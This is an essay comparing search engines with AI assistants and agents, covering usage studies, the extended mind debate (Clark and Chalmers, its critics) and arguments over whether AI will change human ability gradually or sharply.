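# AI assistants as extensions of the mind, and whether they differ in kind from search engines

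## How search engines and AI assistants answer a question

A search engine takes a query and returns existing documents ranked by relevance. The user reads and judges them, then works out an answer. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers the question directly. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text, and it may search the web, calculate or run other programs before it answers. Both are aids to thinking, like writing, libraries and pocket calculators. Some writers hold that the assistant is simply the latest of these. A few go further and follow the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that even a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Others reply that an assistant that could outdo experts would differ in kind from a search engine, or would be dangerous even if it did not. The dispute depends partly on what each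 system does with a question and what the person still has to do.

### Search engines

Google's guide for website owners divides its search engine's work into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers are programs that download a page, then follow its links and download those pages too. They run constantly, and Google has them return more often to pages that seem to change more often.

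The search engine indexes this collection by listing, for each word, the pages that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. To answer a two-word query, the engine looks up the list for each word and keeps the pages that appear on both. Because it does not have to go through the web again, it can search what Google describes as hundreds of billions of pages in a fraction of a second.

Two such lists may have a hundred thousand pages in common, so the order matters a great deal. One ingredient is the match between query and page: a page scores higher if it uses the query's words often, and rare words count for more than common ones. Another is links. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, introduced a measure called PageRank in 1998. In its usual form the score of a page *p* is

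PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

where the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages in all, and *d* is a constant, typically 0.85. A link therefore counts for more when it comes from a page that itself scores well and links to little else. Modern engines add many other signals, the user's location among them. But neither word matching nor PageRank tests whether a page is true. A high rank is evidence that a page is on the topic and that other sites link to it, and the reader has to do the rest.

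### Assistants

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the parameters at each point so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. Both grammar and factual knowledge help with this task. For example, a model will more accurately predict the end of a sentence about which drug the kidneys clear if its parameters somehow encode the pharmacology. After this training, the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

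The language model in an AI assistant can answer from its parameters alone, without consulting a document, but a false statement may then come out as fluently as a true one. The usual remedy is retrieval. The model writes a search query, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the text of the results to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input while it writes. A search engine is thus often one component of an assistant. The model can also calculate by writing a formula or a short program, which the software runs before adding the result to the context. These steps can repeat many times before the user sees anything.

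Assistants vary a good deal in how much they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each of the four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In the donated conversations, the assistants that searched sent on average about two to five queries per prompt, and the queries became more specific with each round as the model added dates, places and names. ChatGPT's searches collected about 43 pages per prompt, far more than most people would open.

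Searching helped three of the four models. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.5 with search and 2.8 without it on the same prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with search than without. Amani and colleagues also traced individual claims to their sources. At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any page the assistant had retrieved, and these were the least accurate. Other AI models did the scoring and agreed only roughly with human raters, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general finding that assistants mix what they have just read with what they learned in training, and that readers cannot easily tell which is which.

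### Five steps, and a doctor's question

Answering a question can be divided into five steps: framing it, finding material, combining the material into an answer, judging whether the answer is right and fits the case, and acting on it. The steps overlap, and people go back and forth between them. Researchers who study how people look for information have made finer distinctions. For instance, *Learning by Chatting* (2026) uses Ellis's model from the early 1990s to compare users of ChatGPT with users of Google. The model lists eight behaviours, including following up connections, browsing, filtering, extracting and verifying. Nearly all of these are ways of finding or judging. The list leaves out composing an answer and acting on it, which is reasonable because library systems did neither at the time.

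For example, a doctor might be choosing between two blood thinners, dabigatran and apixaban, for an 82-year-old man with weak kidneys and an irregular heartbeat that can send blood clots to the brain. The kidneys clear about 80 percent of dabigatran but only about a quarter of apixaban, so dabigatran is more likely to build up in his blood.

In a library, the doctor does nearly everything herself. She decides to ask how much kidney function the patient has left and which drug is safer at that level. She finds the reference works and trial reports using a catalogue. She estimates his kidney function with a standard formula, (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × blood creatinine), which for a man of 60 kilograms with a creatinine of 1.8 gives about 27 millilitres a minute, well under half of normal. Then she checks whether the evidence covers him. The main trial of dabigatran for this condition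 excluded patients below 30 millilitres a minute and the main trial of apixaban excluded those below 25, so only the apixaban trial included patients like him. Finally, she writes the prescription. All this may take her an afternoon.

With a search engine, she finds the American and European prescribing labels for dabigatran in seconds. The American label allows a reduced dose at his level of kidney function, while the European one rules the drug out below 30. She still has to notice the conflict herself, work out why it exists, and decide which label to follow.

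An AI assistant does more of the work than a search engine. The doctor describes the patient, and the assistant retrieves the labels and the trials, runs the formula, explains the conflict between the regulators and recommends apixaban at the lower dose. The assistant does the finding and combining. It also does a little of the framing, since it may ask for the patient's weight or raise an interaction with another of his medicines that the doctor had not considered. The judging is divided awkwardly, because the recommendation already contains a judgement about which evidence to trust and the doctor has to assess that judgement. She can do this well only if she opens the sources or knows the field.

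An agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, could do even more. With access to the hospital's records, it could detect the new laboratory result, raise the question of the drug without being asked, choose apixaban, send the prescription to the pharmacy and book a blood test for the following month. Unless the hospital requires a doctor to approve the prescription, no doctor takes any of these five steps.

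| Step | Library | Search engine | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Doctor | Doctor | Mostly doctor | Machine, within a goal that people set |
| Finding | Doctor, with a catalogue | Mostly machine | Machine | Machine |
| Combining | Doctor | Doctor | Machine | Machine |
| Judging | Doctor | Doctor | Shared | Machine, unless a doctor reviews |
| Acting | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Machine |

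### How people divide their questions

Most people who use AI assistants still use search engines. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Their report, *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search* found that 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also used Google in May 2026, the same share as eight months before. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts people rather than questions, as Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* points out. Someone who has moved all serious research to ChatGPT but looks up shop hours on Google still counts as a Google user.

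Counts of questions show more change. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" at roughly one-fifth of Google's. That number covers only requests that trigger a web search, so it omits questions the model answers from its parameters. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, note that OpenAI's figure for Google has no stated source. Their own data come from the desktop browsing of American households between October 2024 and July 2025. Households that started using ChatGPT made slightly more conventional searches at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks those searches had fallen by about 39 percent of the earlier average. Because households choose when to start, something else in their lives might explain part of the drop. OpenAI's decision to open ChatGPT's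 search feature to people without accounts allowed a cleaner test, since no household had chosen the date. Conventional searching did not detectably change overall after that, though it fell by more than a third among households that had previously searched little.

People also ask the two tools different questions. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 226 Americans in 2025 and sorted what they typed. In about two-thirds of chatbot conversations, people sought information, and in nearly a third they asked the chatbot to write or create something. Of the requests for information, around 60 percent were for an explanation, 24 percent for a summary, and only about 4 percent for a plain fact. People were mainly handing over the work of combining information. However, browsing sessions that included a chatbot usually included a search engine as well.

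Search engines now work partly as assistants. Google places an AI Overview, a generated answer with links to its sources, above the list of results. By mid-2026 overviews appeared on about 40 percent of American Google searches, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), and six in ten of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed said they read such summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that for decades Google chose which sources to show, and users chose what to read and whom to trust. Users make that choice visible when they click on a result, and these clicks have fallen. Using browsing data from 900 people in 2025, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. They followed a link to a source cited in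 the overview in 1 percent of visits to pages with one. Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of query than others, which could explain part of the gap, but two randomised experiments cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* found that the overview itself reduced clicks by about 40 percent.

Many users now take the combined answer and stop there, but they did not check everything before, either. Even without an overview, most visits to a results page ended without a click, and the line of text under a link was presumably enough for many users.

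### The idea of augmentation

The hope that machines would take over some steps in answering a question and leave people the rest is older than the web. In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who had directed his country's wartime research, argued that science had outgrown its methods of finding things. As a remedy, he described an imaginary desk called the memex, which would hold its owner's books, records and letters on microfilm. The owner could join any two items into a "trail" to follow again later or pass on to a colleague. The memex would store and retrieve the material, and the owner would interpret the trails.

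In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider divided the work between people and computers more explicitly. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. Licklider thought a computer could do that work, while people set the goals, supplied the hypotheses and evaluated the results. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued for improving the whole system of a person, language, tools, methods and training. Engelbart thought that better tools change people's methods, which then make room for better tools, so that many small steps can greatly increase ability.

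All three left framing and judging to the person. Licklider, though, did not expect this to last. He was willing to grant that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred. Suppose assistants become better than the best human experts at all five steps: seeing which question about the patient matters, finding the evidence, combining it, catching errors in the result and carrying out the treatment. Would that be a difference in kind, or still only one of degree?

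## When a tool counts as part of a person's mind

One reason to call the difference one of degree is that the assistant might not be separate from its user. If a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, perhaps an excellent assistant improves its user's mind rather than surpassing it. This argument relies on the extended mind thesis, the claim that things outside the body can be literally part of a person's mind when they play the right role in that person's thinking. The word "literally" makes the thesis controversial, since everyone agrees that people think better with pen and paper.

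### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in imagination takes about one second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so they use it to think as well as to move the piece. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates images as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same work outside the skull. Objecting that the button is outside the skull would assume that thinking can't extend beyond it, which is the claim in dispute.

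Philosophers draw what they call the parity principle from cases like this. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it works as a process that we would accept without hesitation as thinking if it happened in the head.

A sceptic could accept this for quick processes such as rotation and still hold that beliefs are only in the head. Clark and Chalmers answer with two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she remembered it, since people keep their beliefs while they think about other things. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise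 believed it before he opened the notebook.

The argument's first premise is that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person does. Its second is that the entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook would add a pointless step to every explanation of his behaviour, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. The difference between the twins' beliefs must therefore lie in their notebooks.

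The remaining differences between Otto and Inga are mostly matters of degree. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but surgery or a few drinks could also cut Inga off from her memory. The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that playing the right role is enough to make something a belief. Philosophers who think belief also requires a particular kind of brain process can reject that premise. Even the paper's two authors were not equally sure of the thesis, and according to a note under the title, their names appear in order of their degree of belief in it.

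### Four conditions, applied to a phone

If Otto had glanced once at a tourist's guidebook, nobody would say that he had believed its contents all along. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make the notebook different:

- **Constancy:** when the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Access:** he can get the information without difficulty.
- **Endorsement:** he automatically accepts what he reads there.
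- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They regard the other three features as crucial. The fewer of the four a case has, the less clearly it is a case of belief. A search engine and an assistant on the same phone have these features to different degrees.

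| Condition | Search engine on a phone | Assistant on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Mostly fails | Passes in part, for heavy users |
| Access | Passes for simple facts | Passes |
| Endorsement | Passes for simple facts | Often passes |
| Past endorsement | Fails, except for pages the user already knows | Fails, except for the user's own notes and files |

The phone is nearly always within reach, and a lost signal matters little, because Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower either. Constant use is a hard condition to meet because it depends on the owner's habits. Otto checks his notebook before he answers, while most people with a phone answer many questions from memory or say that they don't know. Clark and Chalmers treat a readiness to say "I don't know" as a sign that the outside store is not clearly part of what the person believes. Someone who consults an assistant before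 every decision comes closer to Otto, but what a search engine or assistant returns is less stable than what is in his notebook. A search engine may rank different pages first next week. An assistant may answer the same question differently twice in one day, and its developer may replace the model altogether.

The search engine and the assistant both give easy access to the museum's address, but only the assistant does the same for the answer to which of two blood thinners the doctor should choose. The search engine leaves her to work that out herself.

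Endorsement follows a similar pattern. People searching for an address take the top result, but on a disputed question they have to choose among links, which makes automatic acceptance difficult. An assistant usually gives one answer, and many people seem to accept it as it stands, judging by how rarely they open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. A doctor who checks the drug labels and repeats the calculation does not automatically endorse the assistant's output, so for her it remains an adviser. A colleague who prescribes whatever it recommends does meet the condition, so the assistant is more plausibly part of the careless doctor's mind than the careful one's. This is not absurd, because people also accept their own memories without checking, and some of those are false. A tool can therefore count as part of a mind without being reliable.

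Past endorsement is the criterion that search engines and AI assistants both meet least well. A search engine's user has never seen most of the pages it returns, though a page she has read before and goes back to might qualify. An assistant's answer usually did not exist until she asked for it. But an assistant can serve the same purpose as the notebook when it draws on files she has supplied or notes it has saved from earlier conversations.

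In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for counting as part of a person's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Far more people fit that description now. But those conditions concern stored beliefs. Clark and Chalmers require less of a process such as rotating shapes in Tetris: the person and the external part influence each other, both help to steer what the person does, and performance drops if the external part is removed. An assistant that estimates kidney function while a doctor supplies the figures and questions the result meets these requirements fairly comfortably, so it is a better candidate for part of her thinking than for a store of her beliefs.

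### Two objections

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking, as a joke, why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They suggest Clark would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that a thing can be coupled to a process without being part of it. For example, a kettle is coupled to a power station whenever it is on, but it generates no electricity.

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, sets out Clark's reply that he never claimed coupling makes a pencil think. A pencil, like a single neuron, does not think by itself and counts as cognitive only through what it does in a larger system. This answers the joke about the pencil, but it leaves open what makes the larger system a thinking one and where its edges are. Adams and Aizawa answer that real thinking involves states that have meaning in their own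 right. The marks in Otto's notebook mean "53rd Street" only because people agree to read them that way, whereas Inga's memory, they hold, does not depend on anyone's reading. Clark replies that a thinking system can contain some parts of each sort. If so, an assistant's text could be part of its user's thinking even if it means nothing to the machine. Neither side has settled how much of the system can depend on meaning that people assign, which is a small share in Otto's case but may be nearly all of it with an assistant.

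The other common objection is that the thesis would count too many things as part of the mind. The philosopher Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that, under the conditions of constancy, access and endorsement, anyone with a telephone would have true beliefs about every number directory enquiries could supply. By the same reasoning, a person with a phone today would believe most of what is on the internet. Defenders of the thesis usually reply that the conditions should be applied strictly. Hardly anyone consults directory enquiries as Otto consults his notebook, and requiring past endorsement would exclude numbers the caller has never heard.

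That reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to count assistants as part of the mind. If past endorsement is necessary, an assistant's new answers cannot be among the user's standing beliefs. If it is unnecessary, only the user's habits exclude the directory and the web, and habits can change. Oliveira makes the related point that restating the conditions does little to limit the thesis in the case of AI, because an AI system could meet them.

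Rupert preferred a more modest view, on which thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on tools outside it. This view explains much of the same behaviour, including how Otto gets to the museum with his notebook and why he is lost without it. Clark and Chalmers would answer that their account is simpler and lets psychologists group together states that work alike. The choice matters for the theory of mind, but a person can depend just as much on an assistant under either view.

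### When the outside part writes back

Clark still defends the extended mind. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI. The long history of combining minds with tools is a good reason not to treat every new tool as an intrusion on the mind, but it does not show that AI assistants resemble earlier tools. They clearly differ from Otto's notebook in one respect, because Otto wrote every word in it himself, while an assistant produces text that its user did not write.

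Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, try to distinguish AI systems that extend a person from those that do something else. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person and improves their thinking, with all of the benefit lost when the element is removed. If the person's own skill has declined in the meantime, they may end up worse off than before they had the extender. Extension differs from replacement, where the machine does the task; collaboration, where person and machine work as separate parties; and internalisation, where the person learns the machine's method and no longer needs it. Translation can take more than one of these forms. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel is using it as a replacement. Someone who knows a little of both languages, consults the program on hard sentences and corrects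 its mistakes may translate better than either could alone, and the program then extends that person's ability.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that a program must lack autonomy to count as an extension of the mind. By that standard, the same assistant can be an extension when its user argues over each paragraph of a report with it, and a replacement when she tells it to write the next report by itself. Assistants may also stop counting as extensions as developers make them better at working alone. Chalmers similarly suggested in a 2023 talk that ChatGPT might operate too independently to count as an extension of its user's mind.

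Hernández-Orallo and Vold also identify a limit of the parity principle. To apply the principle, we imagine the outside process taking place in a head and ask whether we would call it thinking. That works for rotating a shape or remembering an address, but it gives little guidance when no brain could carry out the process, as with a superhuman assistant. They still believe that tools can extend people by giving them new abilities, but they rely on other arguments.

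Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that writing with AI needs its own category. In their opening example, a speaker is searching for a word to describe a French philosopher's prose and adopts a colleague's suggestion, "abstruse", because it is the word the speaker wanted. Thinking is "midtended" (a blend of "intended" and "extended"), in their terms, when a generating system's contributions become part of a person's intentional production of something and the person keeps some sense of being its author. Older theories compared tools to a potter's clay, which resists and responds but does not anticipate. A language model is more like clay that begins to shape itself according to what the potter seems to want. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo still deny that it is a social partner, because they think it has no purposes of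 its own.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such cases by their width and depth. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock. Most current use of chatbots is shallow, because the user sends a request and the machine returns a finished paragraph or picture. They class this exchange as conversation rather than midtended thinking, which begins at finer scales, as when a program completes a sentence word by word while its user is still composing it. The weak point in their account is the sense of authorship. They admit that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work would be worse, so someone can feel like the author of a sentence after doing very little to produce it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025),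 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, see this risk in schools, where they expect AI to replace some of the students' thinking.

An assistant can also have an external store that works like Otto's notebook. *ChatGPT, extended* describes Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by retrieving passages from Clark's works. It asks whether the model and this store form an extended system. The store closely resembles Otto's notebook in its constancy and ease of access. Otto's past conscious endorsement of what his notebook contains has no obvious counterpart, unless a language model can consciously accept something. If only the store's role matters, however, where the machine ends is as open to question as where the person ends.

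### Control and ownership

Otto decides what goes into his notebook, and he can throw it away. Oliveira argues that the original conditions assume this control and that AI makes it necessary to state it explicitly. Oliveira proposes adding a condition called maintainability, which requires the person to keep judging whether the outside part is reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and to remove it from the system if it is not. Oliveira also wants the machine to be subordinate by design and to have an off switch, and advises people not to couple themselves with such systems until they understand AI better.

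Maintainability conflicts with endorsement, since nobody can accept an answer automatically and scrutinise it at the same moment. Occasional checks might reconcile them, much as people learn when to distrust their memory for names. A more serious problem is that the brain would fail the test. Inga cannot discard her memory when it becomes unreliable, and people in the early stages of dementia often do not notice that their memory is failing. If memory in the head need not pass the test, the parity principle gives no reason to impose it on memory outside the head. Maintainability is more convincing as advice about which extensions are wise than as a criterion for what counts as an extension.

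Companies also keep much of the control over commercial assistants. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, quotes Chalmers's remark that if a phone is part of its owner, stealing it is more like assault than theft. Stronge thinks that Chalmers overlooks the firms behind the phone. Chalmers compares Google with books, cars and heating, as a technology that people come to rely on and mostly benefit from, but Google is a company that profits each time someone uses its search engine. Stronge argues that, on the extended view, a customer with a phone contract pays monthly rent on part of their own mind, and that this part contains advertisements. Stronge proposes public or cooperative ownership of such tools, democratic oversight of their design, and AI systems that run on people's own devices and under their control. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that users should not have an extension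 taken away because they can no longer afford it.

The conditions for extension concern how a thing functions, not who legally owns it. A leased pacemaker regulates the heartbeat as well as one that the patient owns. It is therefore too quick to reverse the argument above and conclude that, because companies own their models and nobody can own part of someone else's mind, the models are not parts of minds.

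Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo give an example of how a company might use its position. A diner hesitates over the wine, and a pair of AI glasses quietly recommends a white that suits the fish, the weather and the diner's taste. The producer has paid for the recommendation. Unprompted, the diner might well have chosen that bottle or either of two others on the list. Because the suggestion arrives while the diner is still deciding, it does not feel like advertising. People can object to this without accepting the extended mind thesis, but the thesis explains why the objection might go beyond consumer protection, since the company would be interfering with how the diner forms an intention.

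### The man who placed the stones

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and a good amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nobody concluded that Huang had become better than Lee. But suppose Huang had worn an earpiece connected to AlphaGo for years, consulted it before every move and always accepted its choice. He would then meet the conditions of constancy, access and endorsement. Would he be a superhuman player with an extended mind, or a person relaying AlphaGo's moves?

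Otto's case supports the extended reading less than it seems to, because the museum's address was in the notebook before Otto looked, whereas AlphaGo's move was not stored anywhere until the program calculated it. Huang could not have believed beforehand that it was the best move, just as someone who knows how to divide does not already believe the answer to every division problem. He might instead have an ability. One can test whose ability it is by replacing each part in turn. Huang would lose to Lee without AlphaGo, but AlphaGo would play exactly the same if anyone else who can follow instructions took Huang's place. Otto's notebook, by contrast, would be of little use to a stranger, because its entries serve Otto's plans.

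This makes it natural to say that the skill is AlphaGo's, but does not quite prove it. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can be part of another's mind. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, to recognise people for him. She served as his memory while still having a mind of her own, so the outside part could belong to two minds at once. But Wooden still decided whom to talk to and what to say, whereas Huang, in the imagined case, decides only to play.

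There are other ways to describe the arrangement. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* discusses human-extended machine cognition, in which a human forms part of a machine's processing. Huang would then be AlphaGo's hand. Researchers on distributed cognition, which *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts with the extended mind, study how a whole group of people and tools does a piece of work. They could simply say that the pair won. That is accurate, but it offers little help in deciding who deserves the credit or, in a hospital, who is responsible for a mistake.

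The most defensible answer is that the thinking belongs to a person to the extent that the person directs it, can tell good results from bad and would sometimes reject them. Huang does almost none of this. A doctor whose assistant is superhuman at all five steps, from framing the question to carrying out the treatment, would be in nearly the same position, even if the machine were always at hand and she trusted it completely. She might still choose the goal, that the patient should get well, which gives her some claim to the thinking. We can't use the parity principle to decide how much, because it was meant for deciding whether a process is thinking. Here no one disputes that something like thinking is going on, only whose it is.

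### Pace and safety

The extended mind thesis is about where a mind ends, and implies nothing about how fast minds change. Clark and Chalmers imagine people plugging modules into their brains, and hold that a new module's work is as cognitive as if the module had always been there. A person could therefore extend their mind with a superhuman ability in a single afternoon. Tools could also improve slowly for centuries without becoming part of anyone's mind. The claim that an AI is part of its user is therefore not evidence that AI will change human life gradually.

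The thesis also does not imply that the change will be safe. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes what someone else has slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. New Scientist describes a similar experiment, conducted at the University of Waterloo in 2019, in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When a word that did not belong appeared in their record, they were highly confident that it had been on the original list. The article also mentions Clark's concern that people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. If the thesis is true, such failures are worse because they damage the person as well as their equipment.

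*Instrumental succession* (2026) presents AI as the early stage of a merger between human and digital thinking, and adds that a few powerful people and companies are setting the merger's terms, often with little deliberation. Even a merger on the user's own terms would not change the user's intentions. Someone who wants to start an epidemic may use an assistant so constantly and skilfully that it counts as part of their mind, but the epidemic would be just as deadly.

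## The argument that AI extends people gradually

The extended mind thesis leaves the pace of change open, so anyone who expects AI to change human life gradually needs a separate argument. The usual one is historical. Writing, printing, calculators and search engines each added to what people could do, and people adapted to each of them over years or decades. AI, on this view, is the next tool in the series. Few authors defend the whole argument, but its parts fit together as follows:

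1. Human ability has long come from brains, tools and other people together.
2. Better tools already help people build better tools, and this has not led to runaway growth.
3. AI is another such tool.
4. When people remove one bottleneck, others, such as hardware, energy, experiments and institutions, set the pace.
5. So we should not expect a sharp break.

The first four are claims about how things have worked so far, and the fifth is a forecast. Even if all four are true, they make the forecast likely rather than certain.

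Many writers who defend these premises were arguing against an "intelligence explosion", which would be more dramatic than a sharp break. The mathematician I. J. Good used the term in the 1960s, when he suggested that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, starting a process in which machines left people far behind. Ruling out such an explosion within months would still leave room for smaller breaks, including one between search engines and assistants.

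### Brains, tools and other people

Engineers design new machines with software that makes drawings and calculations no person could make by hand. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*, describes human ingenuity as only one component of the large system of tools that produces new tools. Vinding has applied the same idea to people's advantage over lions. He argues that people have it because they walk upright, speak, use their hands precisely and have brains that can take in a culture, which over many generations let them make tools that keep lions at a distance. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because a brilliant head with no arms or legs could do nothing about a lion.

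In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observe that people today hardly differ in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They conclude that biology does not fix the limits of human ability, and that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is the quantity to watch. They see no useful sense in which an AI system is more intelligent than people aided by AI.

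In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a similar distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and what they call techne, the wider ability to solve problems with artefacts and other means. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously and now varies much more from person to person. A machine whose techne improved steadily would therefore overtake the worst-equipped people long before the best-equipped, so Jebari and Lundborg expect a prolonged transition.

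In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, used the same premise against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence develops only in a suitable body and culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language properly, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. If achievement depended only on the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and perhaps ruling the world. Since they are not, Chollet expected a superhuman brain in ordinary human surroundings to achieve little more than a clever person does.

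Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main objection is that the differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains share one design and run at much the same speed. The distance from an ordinary person to a genius is therefore very short compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to a person. Human powers would look almost supernatural to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees also have hands, companions and an environment, yet none has walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky asks anyone who thinks surroundings would hold back a superhuman machine to explain why the same reasoning would not also rule out humans far outdoing chimpanzees.

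He also compares 2017 with 1517. Someone in 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because it relies on a relation between the pressure and temperature of gases that nobody knew about yet. A more capable mind might likewise solve problems by methods that people would not recognise as solutions until they worked.

These two comparisons support different conclusions. Brains barely changed between 1517 and 2017, so the gap between those years came almost entirely from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Vinding and Chollet would predict, and it took five centuries to develop. The gap between chimpanzees and humans does involve brains. Most of the human achievements that would astonish a chimpanzee are only a few thousand years old, but chimpanzees have had just as long and have built nothing comparable. The first premise still holds, because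 ability comes from brains and tools together, but a better brain could make a large difference. If ability is more like the product of the two than their sum, improving the brain multiplies the value of every existing tool, and a new superhuman machine would start with all of those tools.

### Tools that build better tools

Ramez Naam, a software engineer, argued in 2010 that greater-than-human intelligences already existed, in the form of groups of people who work together using software and online stores of knowledge. His example, in a passage that Vinding quotes at length, is the chip maker Intel. Large teams of people and computers at Intel design new processors, which make the company's computers faster. Its engineers can then run more detailed simulations and hand more of the design work to software when they develop the next generation. Intel had therefore been improving itself for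 decades, but it had not far outpaced everyone else. Its percentage growth had slowed as it became larger, and so had Google's. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful, but that negative feedback usually appears as well and slows things down.

Vinding adds that even such a company makes up a tiny part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it for everything else. The question of whether intelligence can explode then becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply a few times, but thinks recent trends in growth and computer hardware give some reason to doubt that it will soon do so again.

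Chollet made a stronger claim than Naam. He listed other loops of this kind, such as robots that make better robots and investors who reinvest their profits, and said science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Yet he judged that science advances at a linear pace, with physics making about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed with parts of the essay but not this one. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to get more results. For instance, quantum physics helped engineers build better computers, which physicists now use to run simulations. Barak expected the acceleration to continue mainly through better tools and better understanding rather than through simulated geniuses. His position is close to Naam's, except that he sees the loop speeding up. Yudkowsky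 thought a graph of world economic output was enough to refute the claim that self-improving systems grow linearly.

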